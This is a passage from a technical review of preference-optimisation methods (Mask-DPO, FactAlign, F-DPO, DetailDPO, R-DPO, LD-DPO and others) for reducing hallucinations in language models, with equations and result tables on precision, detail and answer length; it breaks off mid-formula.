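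Scoring answers against Wikipedia can catch such errors. In FactTune, precision on Llama-2 biographies was 88.0% with Wikipedia scores and 78.3% with maximum confidence, though the comparison favours the Wikipedia scores because FActScore both produced them and graded the results. For ACPO's second round of training, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues sampled new answers from the trained Phi-3-mini and repeated the procedure. The model's average consistency score rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but its precision on biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. They attribute the fall to overfitting on the training prompts, which the consistency score did not reveal.

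## Directing the training signal at single facts

FactTune and FLAME give each answer a single score, but most answers mix true and false sentences. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, point out that DPO therefore also rewards the false sentences in a chosen answer and penalises the true sentences in a rejected one. Suppose that two answers about Yo-Yo Ma form a preference pair:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
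|---|---|
| He was born in Paris. (true) | He was born in 1955. (true) |
| He plays the cello. (true) | He was born in Vienna. (false) |
| He studied at Yale. (false) | He studied at Princeton. (false) |

The first answer wins because two of its three sentences are true, compared with one in the second. But training on this pair also pushes the model towards the claim about Yale and away from the correct birth year. This happens because the implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its sentences:

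$$u(y)=\beta\sum_{i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$th sentence and $s_{<i}$ stands for the sentences before it. DPO uses only the total, so it treats every sentence in the chosen answer as good and every sentence in the rejected answer as bad.

Over many pairs, these mistakes partly cancel out, since true claims appear more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Detailed answers are still at a disadvantage when precision decides which answer is chosen. If an answer with 20 true claims loses to a shorter, safer one, training lowers the probability of all 20.

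### Leaving sentences out of the loss

Mask-DPO keeps the pairs but removes the misleading sentences from the loss. Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question from Llama-3.1 8B. They then used ANAH-v2, a model they had trained to detect hallucinations, to label every sentence. An answer's score is the share of its sentences that contain no hallucination, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The loss uses two partial sums:

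$$M_w=\sum_{\substack{\text{true } s_i\\ \text{in } y_w}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})},\qquad M_l=\sum_{\substack{\text{false } s_j\\ \text{in } y_l}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(\beta M_w-\beta M_l\big)$$

In the example, the sentences about Paris and the cello count on the chosen side, and those about Vienna and Princeton count on the rejected side. The sentences about Yale and 1955 no longer count, although the model still reads them as context for the sentences that follow.

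Gu and colleagues tested the method on 177 questions about topics outside the training set, such as "What is a hei-tiki?", and on 183 biographies. The ANAH-v2 figures below are totals for all 177 questions, and the FActScore figures are averages per answer.

| Llama-3.1 8B | Questions, ANAH-v2: true / false sentences | Questions, FActScore: correct / incorrect facts | Biographies, FActScore: correct / incorrect facts |
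|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 / 476 | 5.95 / 21.29 | 16.83 / 31.57 |
| FactTune | 657 / 499 | 7.45 / 23.08 | 15.93 / 23.97 |
| Mask-DPO | 548 / 161 | 5.90 / 18.59 | 12.16 / 15.24 |

Mask-DPO raised the share of true sentences, as measured by ANAH-v2, from 49.2% to 77.5%, while FactTune reached 56.8%. But ANAH-v2 was also used to select the training pairs. FActScore, which was not used in Mask-DPO's training, rose much less on the same questions, from 19.4% to 25.6%, and the number of correct facts barely changed.

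On biographies, Mask-DPO halved the number of incorrect facts but also removed 28% of the correct ones. FactTune removed only 5% of the correct facts, and its precision was nearly as high, at 38.0% compared with 39.4% for Mask-DPO. With $K=20$, the averages in the table give an F1@K of about 0.53 for FactTune, 0.51 for Mask-DPO and 0.49 for the original model.

The mask probably did not cause this loss. When Gu and colleagues trained on the same data without the mask, ANAH-v2 counted 447 true and 206 false sentences on the test questions. Adding the mask produced about 100 more true sentences and 45 fewer false ones. Measured by FActScore, it added only 0.2 correct facts per answer.

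Gu and colleagues' method of choosing pairs is a more likely cause, because ranking answers by their share of true sentences favours short, safe ones. ANAH-v2 also classes sentences that contain no facts as free of hallucination, so empty remarks can raise an answer's score. The mask protects true sentences in rejected answers, but the method does not reward answers for containing more facts.

Gu and colleagues also tested Lin and colleagues' finding that more accurate training answers can make a worse model. They had Llama write the chosen answers with a reference document and the rejected ones without it. The trained model wrote 877 true sentences and 1,347 false ones, so only 39.4% were true, ten points lower than before training. Training on answers from a different model, InternLM2 7B, raised the share of true sentences, but only to 59.4%.

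Gu and colleagues also argue that Mask-DPO changes the knowledge stored in the model, as well as how often it gives its better answers. If training only made good answers more frequent, the original model should catch up when given enough attempts. But when they kept the best of 256 sampled answers to each question, the trained model scored 94.1% and the original scored 81.0%. This is weak evidence of new knowledge, because the score is the share of sentences that are correct, and a model can raise it by writing fewer risky sentences.

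### Rewarding supported sentences and detailed answers

*FactAlign* combines sentence labels with a whole-answer label that takes the amount of detail into account. It uses KTO, which needs no pairs. This suits sentences, since two answers to the same question rarely contain sentences that match up one to one. The sentence-level version, fKTO, treats the prompt and all earlier sentences as the prompt, and the next sentence as the answer. The full loss is

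$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}}$$

with $\lambda=2$, so the sentence part has twice the weight. A sentence counts as good only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. A whole answer counts as good only if its F1@100 is above 0.75.

An answer needs many claims to pass that threshold. An answer with 60 claims, all supported, scores exactly 0.75 and so counts as bad. At 80% precision, an answer needs at least 89 claims to count as good. The sentence labels instead favour less detail, because a sentence with several claims is more likely to contain an error than a sentence with one.

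The main test used LongFact prompts, with an added request for as many details and examples as possible. The claim counts below are approximate because they are the published average number of claims multiplied by the published precision.

| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Supported / unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B after SFT | 61.7 | 77.4% | 52 / 15 |
| Gemma 2B with FactAlign | 86.5 | 79.6% | 108 / 28 |
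| Phi-3-mini | 66.9 | 74.4% | 61 / 21 |
| Phi-3-mini with FactAlign | 82.3 | 78.3% | 84 / 23 |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.0 | 71.9% | 87 / 34 |
| Llama-3 8B with FactAlign | 87.3 | 78.5% | 104 / 29 |

All three models gave more supported claims, but only Llama-3 gave fewer unsupported ones. Gemma's answers roughly doubled in size, as did the number of unsupported claims in them. On biographies, FActScore precision rose by about three points for Gemma and Phi-3-mini and eight for Llama-3, again with more claims per answer. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 4.41 to 5.70 out of 10 for Gemma and barely changed for the other two.

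In experiments on Gemma, one round of training with only whole-answer labels raised F1@100 to 73.1 but lowered precision from 77.4% to 73.3%. One round with sentence labels as well raised F1@100 to 77.1 and precision to 78.4%, so the sentence labels kept the longer answers from becoming less accurate. Two more rounds, each with new answers from the latest model, raised F1@100 to its final score of 86.5.

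FactAlign also depends on UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts and ranked answers with no special focus on facts. Training on UltraFeedback alone raised Gemma's F1@100 to 68.9 but lowered precision to 69.9%. Without UltraFeedback, the model began to repeat itself and its F1@100 was 61.3, slightly below the SFT model's. Amatya and colleagues also saw no gain when they retrained without it. Part of FactAlign's benefit therefore seems to come from ordinary preference data, which already tends to lengthen answers.

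*FactAlign* also shows that developers can choose how to balance accuracy against detail. In one experiment, it labelled some training answers by precision and others by recall. Using only precision labels produced the most precise model, using only recall labels produced the highest recall, and mixtures fell in between.

### Pairs about a single fact

Mask-DPO and FactAlign still train on long answers. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added preference pairs that each concern only one fact, to improve accuracy on subjects and tasks outside the training data.

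They first ranked biographies by FActScore, as FactTune does, and trained two chat models on about 2,750 pairs each. They compared five preference methods, including DPO and KTO. They tested the models on 44 new biographies, 100 open-ended FAVA prompts, 946 short questions about people and things connected with them, and 986 questions with a false premise. One false-premise question was why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he actually won the 1921 prize.

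Most of the methods improved biographies but did little for FAVA answers, and accuracy on short questions fell. To find out why, Yuan and colleagues compared Llama-2 before and after training. For each token in an answer from the trained model, they gave the original model the same preceding text and checked whether it ranked that token lower. Such shifts were about a third as common in FAVA answers as in biographies. Yuan and colleagues conclude that training on biographies had barely changed how the model wrote about other things.

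This explains the small gains on open-ended prompts, but not all of the results. Llama-3's behaviour on false-premise questions changed considerably after DPO, with accuracy falling from 82.9% to 56.0%.

Their remedy is APEFT, which builds extra pairs in three steps:

1. ChatGPT splits the biographies in the existing pairs into single facts.
2. The model judges several times whether each fact is true or false. A fact counts as "potentially known" if some of the judgements are right and others are wrong.
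3. For each potentially known fact, the true-or-false question becomes the prompt, a right judgement becomes the chosen answer and a wrong one becomes the rejected answer.

This avoids facts that the model never gets right, since training on them could encourage guessing, and facts that it always gets right, since it would learn little from them. Yuan and colleagues added 2,063 such pairs to the biography pairs. The table shows the results for DPO, with the numbers of correct and incorrect facts per answer in brackets.

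| Model | Biographies: precision | FAVA: precision | False premises: accuracy | Short questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 82.1% (27.4 / 6.0) | 60.4% (18.5 / 12.0) | 23.0% | 68.1% |
| + DPO | 87.4% (29.2 / 4.3) | 62.4% (19.1 / 11.5) | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| + DPO with single-fact pairs | 88.1% (28.2 / 3.9) | 63.7% (18.9 / 11.1) | 39.0% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 86.4% (33.9 / 5.4) | 69.1% (27.0 / 12.0) | 82.9% | 74.3% |
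| + DPO | 91.9% (35.8 / 3.2) | 72.3% (29.2 / 10.8) | 56.0% | 70.2% |
| + DPO with single-fact pairs | 90.7% (35.2 / 3.6) | 69.5% (25.4 / 10.5) | 67.3% | 77.3% |

Adding the single-fact pairs raised the average over the four tests for both models and all five methods. But for Llama-3, the gains came mostly from short answers. On FAVA, its precision and number of correct facts fell with every method. With DPO, it gave almost four fewer correct facts per answer than without the new pairs, and its average over the four tests was still below the original model's.

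A model cannot do well on these extra pairs by saying less, because both answers in a pair judge the same fact. But the pairs also don't encourage detail in long answers. Yuan and colleagues did count correct facts, and their counts show that learning to judge single facts does not reliably lead a model to state more correct facts.

### Correcting pairs that favour the false answer

In the preference pairs described so far, the chosen answer has always been the more accurate one. In ordinary preference data it often isn't, because people and judge models may prefer a confident answer to a correct one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers a fluent sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra".

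Their method, F-DPO, labels whole answers rather than single facts, but it makes differences in accuracy count for more. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gives each answer a label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)-\beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big),\qquad \Delta h=h_l-h_w$$

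After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated, and 0 if both answers have the same label. When $\Delta h$ is 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

The margin makes training push harder and for longer. Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda=100$, which would give a margin of 10 with $\beta=0.1$, a common value. The push from a pair would then stay close to its maximum until the factual answer's implicit reward was nearly 10 ahead, whereas in ordinary DPO it has mostly faded at a lead of 2. However, the factual answer can still lose probability, as it can in ordinary DPO.

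The training data came from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors, then added these false versions to the data. In 20,000 of the final 45,000 pairs, one answer was factual and the other hallucinated. The table gives the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy.

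| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO led to less hallucination than ordinary DPO in all seven, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than before training. Both parts of the method, swapping and the margin, usually helped. For Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 0.080 with ordinary DPO, 0.036 with swapping alone, 0.032 with the margin alone, and 0.008 with both.

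These results depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the training answers and also scored the tests. Its scores agreed fairly well with human scores on a sample of answers, with a correlation of 0.8. On AlpacaEval, where hallucination was already rare for most of the models, the gains were small or absent. Qwen3-8B had improved the most on the held-out prompts, but on AlpacaEval its hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030 and its helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10.

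TruthfulQA gives better evidence that the improvement does not come just from saying less, because in its multiple-choice version the model picks between fixed answers. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

F-DPO's labels have a mixed effect on detail. The labelling instructions tell GPT-4o-mini to mark vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, which should discourage empty replies. But a single error is enough to mark down a whole answer. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, and one with 20 claims has only a 36% chance.

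Chaduvula and colleagues did not report answer lengths or numbers of claims, so it is unclear which effect is stronger. Helpfulness scores, which take completeness into account, rose for all seven models on the held-out prompts and changed little on AlpacaEval for most of them. However, Chaduvula and colleagues describe F-DPO's written answers to TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise.

### Changing one detail at a time

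The false versions in F-DPO's data contain several errors each. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) change exactly one detail per false version in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*. Their models read up to 15 regulatory documents, on subjects such as hydrogen storage, and list the requirements that apply to a given case. Even a small mistake, such as a pressure limit of 75 megapascals (MPa) instead of 70, could make a storage tank unsafe.

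The method, DetailDPO, starts from a correct answer and creates the rejected answer by altering only one detail. It may raise or lower a number by 10–20%, swap a unit without converting the value, broaden or narrow the scope of a rule, weaken "shall" to "should", or change or drop a condition.

When the rejected answer differs from the preferred one only in a few altered details, training focuses on those details. In the DPO loss, the tokens before the change cancel exactly, because both answers have the same words in the same context. Identical tokens after the change cancel only approximately, because the text before them differs slightly. Liu and colleagues found that the average training signal per token was 3.8 times as large for the altered details as for other tokens, compared with 1.1 times in generic DPO, which used randomly generated rejected answers.

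The design gives the model no reason to leave details out, because in most pairs both answers state the detail and only one gets it right. When the altered detail is a condition, the rejected answer sometimes omits it, and in those pairs training directly penalises the omission.

Liu and colleagues built a test from 172 real documents and 150 synthetic ones, and kept the documents used for testing out of the training data. The error rate is the share of details in the reference answers that the model got wrong. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are:

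| Detail | Example of an error | Before training | Generic DPO | DetailDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 75 MPa instead of 70 MPa | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Unit | 70 bar instead of 70 MPa | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Scope | All storage instead of stationary storage | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Obligation | "Should" instead of "shall" | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Condition | No mention that a rule applies only above 50 MPa | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
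| All details | | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

DetailDPO made about a quarter fewer errors than generic DPO. It also made fewer errors on documents from other fields, without further training. Its error rate was 0.15 on financial filings, compared with 0.18 for generic DPO, and 0.14 on medical guidelines, compared with 0.17. It still made more errors on long inputs, with an error rate of 0.15 on the longest and 0.08 on the shortest.

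The error rate covers every detail in the reference answer, so a missing detail counts as an error, as it would for recall, and a model cannot improve its score by saying less. But the measure does not penalise a model for inventing extra requirements, so it would miss some hallucinations that precision would catch.

Training on nearly identical pairs also risks likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answer's probability that Razin and colleagues described. The lower error rates suggest that this did little harm here, perhaps partly because the correct value appears in the documents the model is reading. A model answering from memory might not know the correct value, and training it to prefer one precise number over another could then teach it to guess.

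## Why trained answers become shorter or longer

Some of the methods described so far made answers longer and others made them shorter. FactAlign roughly doubled the length of Gemma's answers, while FactTune's maximum-confidence version removed 28% of the correct facts from Llama-1's biographies. The change in length depends largely on how developers choose the preferred answer. People and judge models often prefer longer answers, whereas ranking by precision often favours shorter ones.

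### How a small preference for length grows

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) were the first to study length in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two collections of human preferences, one of conversations with an assistant and the other of short summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the conversations (79.6 tokens compared with 75.7) and 8% longer in the summaries (37.9 compared with 35.2). After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data.

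To find out why, Park and colleagues compared the implicit reward with answer length. The two had little or no correlation for answers in the training data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward for answers the trained model wrote. The model seems to have learned a weak preference for length and then applied it to answers much longer than those it was trained on.

Most of the lengthening happened early. Within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, answers on the conversations were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked at that point, and further training made the answers longer without raising it.

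Some reward models favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. The oldest, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the wordier one, but only 50% of the time when it was the more concise one. The four newer models were more accurate when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, picked the correct solution 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% of the time when it was wordy. This pattern may not hold for biographies, where longer answers can include more facts.

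Model judges and people also often disagree about whether an answer is too long. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a Llama-3.1 70B judge agreed with human experts 98% of the time on safety and 78% on factual accuracy, but only 63% on conciseness.

### How length enters the DPO loss

DPO's implicit reward can be written as a sum over tokens, just as Mask-DPO splits it into a sum over sentences. A longer answer has more terms, so the same small change in every token's log probability has a larger effect on its reward. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the log probability of every token in both answers by 0.05. The reward then rises by 1.5 for a 300-token answer and by 1.0 for a 200-token answer. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47 if the longer answer is the chosen one, but rises to 0.97 if the shorter one is. On pairs with a longer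 chosen answer, training can therefore lower the loss by raising the probability of every token, regardless of the content.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different explanation. They start from the fact that longer answers usually have much lower probabilities, and compare how sensitive the loss is to the probabilities of the two answers:

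$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

The loss is more sensitive to the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. One argument is that when the chosen answer is longer, training mainly makes that answer more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, training mainly makes it less likely, which does not necessarily make the short chosen answer more likely. Pairs with a long chosen answer would then lengthen answers more than pairs with a long rejected answer shorten them.

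The ratio does not show by itself that DPO favours long answers, because it measures sensitivity to probabilities. The formula for a training step uses log probabilities, and DPO's loss is equally sensitive to those of the two answers, whatever their lengths. The number of tokens summed in each log probability still matters, however, and experiments clearly show that answers get longer.

### Corrections for length

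Park and colleagues added a penalty of $\alpha$ per token to the goal of training. In the DPO loss, the penalty becomes an extra term, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a lead of 1. This cuts the pair's initial weight in training from 0.5 to 0.27, so the model learns less from it. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73 and the model learns more. On the conversations, the model trained with this loss, R-DPO, gave answers little more than half as long as those from ordinary DPO and had a higher win rate.

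Liu, Bai and colleagues' correction, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends beyond the length of the shorter one. If the shorter answer has $m$ tokens, LD-DPO replaces the log probability of each answer with

$$\sum_{t\le m}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\kappa\sum_{t>m}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Setting $\kappa=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\kappa=0$ ignores the excess. The best values for the three chat models tested were between 0.3 and 0.6. Setting $\kappa=0$ gave worse results, which suggests that the extra text contains some of what people prefer.

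The table shows the average number of tokens per answer on the AlpacaEval 2 test. SamPO, an earlier method, reduces the effect of length by computing rewards from a sample of tokens.

| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, SFT | 220 | 266 | 198 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama-2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama-3 8B, SFT | 167 | 235 | 155 | 200 | 144 |
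| Llama-3 8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 318 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, SFT | 173 | 204 | 168 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 365 | 399 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the answers of all six models, by 8–41%. On MT-Bench, it lengthened the answers of five models but shortened those of the Qwen2 chat model from 359 tokens to 321. LD-DPO had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for every model, after an adjustment for the judge's preference for length. For the Llama-3 chat model, it won 44.0% of comparisons, compared with 40.2% for DPO.

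SimPO, another method, divides an answer's log probability by its number of tokens. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this a direct remedy for length bias. In Liu, Bai and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were always shorter than DPO's and longer than LD-DPO's.

Later work confirms that DPO lengthens answers, but its results for the corrections are less favourable. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used 30,847 judgements from 227 human annotators. Ordinary DPO lengthened the answers of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 289 to 385 tokens and those of Llama-3.1 8B from 310 to 378. SamPO did not shorten them. R-DPO removed 77% of the increase for Qwen and 89% for Llama, but it seems to have over-corrected, leaving the models biased towards short answers. At $\alpha=0.02$, a strength used before with Park and colleagues' method, Qwen's answers fell to 138 tokens.

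Ferrara and colleagues' method estimates how strongly the annotators favour long answers and adjusts the loss to account for this. It removed about half of the increase in length. They also prove that one cannot tell from the annotators' votes how much of a shared preference for length is bias, because the votes would be the same whether long answers were better or every annotator just liked length. Any correction therefore includes a decision about how much to value length. This matters for informativeness because people may prefer a longer answer for the facts it adds.

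### Why precision favours the shortest answer

Suppose a model could make five claims about a person, with probabilities of being true of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. It makes the claims most likely to be true first. The table shows the expected results for answers of different lengths, including their F1@K with $K=5$.

| Claims made | Expected precision | Expected correct claims | Expected false claims | Expected F1@5 |
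|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.85 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 3.65 | 1.35 | 0.73 |

Each added claim lowers expected precision but raises the expected number of correct claims. The one-claim answer scores highest on precision, although the five-claim answer contains almost four times as many correct claims. The five-claim answer scores highest on F1@5, even though its last claim is more likely to be false than true. A reader who minds a false claim as much as they value a true one would want only the first four claims.

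Preference pairs turn this modest difference in expected precision into a consistent signal. If the claims are independent, the one-claim answer has higher precision than the five-claim answer 79% of the time, lower precision 5% of the time, and equal precision otherwise. A developer who discards the ties and ranks by precision would mark the one-claim answer as chosen in 94% of the remaining pairs.

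Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in real training data. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so DPO can teach a model to write much shorter answers. A model that learns simply to write less will leave out true statements as well as false ones.

Some corrections designed for ordinary preference data could make this worse. R-DPO gives extra weight to pairs whose chosen answer is shorter, and ranking by precision mostly produces such pairs. LD-DPO should do less harm, because it reduces the penalty on the extra text in a long rejected answer. But neither method was designed for factuality pairs, and their developers measured length and general quality without counting facts.

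Precision can also reward longer answers if the added claims are filler that is trivial but true. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) points out this risk for a medical model trained with reinforcement learning. If five of an answer's 20 claims are false, adding 20 trivial true claims lowers the hallucination rate from 25% to 12.5% without correcting any errors.

### Pairs of equal length

A simple remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. Chen and colleagues did this when they trained Llama-3.1 8B to reason before answering factual questions. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and considered only pairs that met two conditions:

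$$\left|1-\frac{|y_w|}{|y_l|}\right|\le 0.1,\qquad P(y_w)-P(y_l)>0.1$$

The two answers in a pair could differ in length by at most 10%, and the chosen answer's precision $P$ had to be more than 0.1 higher than the rejected answer's. Each prompt contributed the qualifying pair with the largest difference in precision, and prompts with no qualifying pair were dropped. About 4,000 prompts gave 3,700 pairs.

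Before DPO, the model was fine-tuned on the most precise of ten answers to each of a set of other prompts, regardless of length. The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is against the original model, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Llama-3.1 8B | Precision | Detail level | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| After SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
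| After SFT and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

After SFT on the most precise answers, the model gave a quarter fewer correct facts. DPO on length-matched pairs then raised the average above its original level, although the detail level stayed below the original on two of the six sets. This is consistent with length matching protecting detail, but SFT and DPO also differ in other ways. Despite the gain in precision and detail, the judge preferred the final model's answers to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons. Matching length does not ensure that the chosen answer in a pair is relevant or helpful, so a judge assessing either quality may prefer the rejected answer.

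Answers of equal length can also differ in detail. Suppose that two answers have 100 words each. One makes 10 claims, nine of them true, and the other makes 20, 14 of them true. The pair meets both conditions, and the chosen answer is the one with nine true claims. Training on many such pairs could teach a model to keep its answers long but put fewer facts in them. Pairing answers that have the same number of supported claims would address this more directly.

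A 10% tolerance also allows chosen answers to be consistently shorter or longer than rejected ones. In Park and colleagues' data, the average difference in length was only 5–8%, yet DPO doubled the length of the model's answers. Individual pairs in that data often differed by much more, so the comparison is rough, but it would be sensible to check that the chosen answers are not shorter on average.

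A stricter approach is to match the wording as well. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) paired summaries that differed in only a few words. For example, they took the two most probable summaries from a search over likely wordings. They kept a pair only if two automatic measures of consistency with the source agreed on which summary was better. Such pairs can differ only slightly in length or style, and the researchers found them more effective than dissimilar pairs when the preference labels were accurate enough.

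### Missing facts in summaries and medical answers

An answer can become shorter without losing facts. "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist, and it is worth noting that he was born in the city of Paris in the year 1955" has 23 words. "The cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1955" gives the same facts in ten. Word counts therefore cannot show whether training has removed padding or information. Someone has to list what the answer should contain and count what is missing, which is easier when the answer describes a given document or picture.

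In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn hospital notes into discharge instructions for patients. A detector flagged unsupported medical content in a model's summary, and the model revised the summary in several rounds. Training used the revised version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary counted the hallucinations and rated the quality.

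For Llama-3.1 8B, DPO on these pairs reduced hallucinations from 29 to 15. The relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90, so there is no sign that the summaries became less useful. SFT on summaries written by clinicians instead raised hallucinations to 57 and lowered relevance to 3.03.

The whole reduction came from unsupported additions, which fell from 21 to seven, while statements that contradicted the notes stayed at eight. A model can remove an unsupported addition by leaving it out, but it often has to correct a contradiction, so the model may mainly have learned what not to add. Seethakantha and colleagues did not count the important facts that the summaries left out, and a relevance rating measures such omissions only indirectly.

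Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, provide a way to count omissions in answers to patients' questions. Each question comes with a list of statements that an answer must include and others that would be nice to include. For the antidepressant Lexapro, one required statement is that patients should consult a healthcare provider before stopping it. Two scores use these lists:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{\text{required statements that the answer supports}}{\text{all required statements}}$$

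$$\text{hallucination}=\frac{\text{listed statements that the answer contradicts}}{\text{all listed statements}}$$

An answer that says almost nothing would have a low hallucination score but also low comprehensiveness. The hallucination score misses invented claims that don't contradict anything on the lists. The scores are also fairly coarse, because most of the question sets average only two or three required statements per question.

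### Missed objects in image descriptions

Photographs with labelled objects allow a more direct test, because a program can count both the objects a description invents and the ones it misses. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that describes images, with four versions that other researchers had trained with preference optimisation to reduce hallucinations. The models described 500 photographs in detail. In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of object mentions that refer to something not in the picture, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the descriptions name.

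| Model | Hallucination rate | Recall | Different objects named | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four trained models invented fewer objects but missed more real ones. RLAIF-V's descriptions were slightly longer than the original model's but named one fewer object on average. Lee also combined accuracy and recall into an F1 score that counts each object once per description. None of the four models improved this score significantly.

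To estimate how much of the gain a model could get just by naming fewer objects, Lee made the original model stop earlier. The method raises the score of the token that ends a text, so that the model chooses it sooner. Lee increased this score until the original model's recall matched that of each trained model, then compared hallucination rates:

$$s=\frac{H_{\text{original}}-H_{\text{stopped}}}{H_{\text{original}}-H_{\text{trained}}}$$

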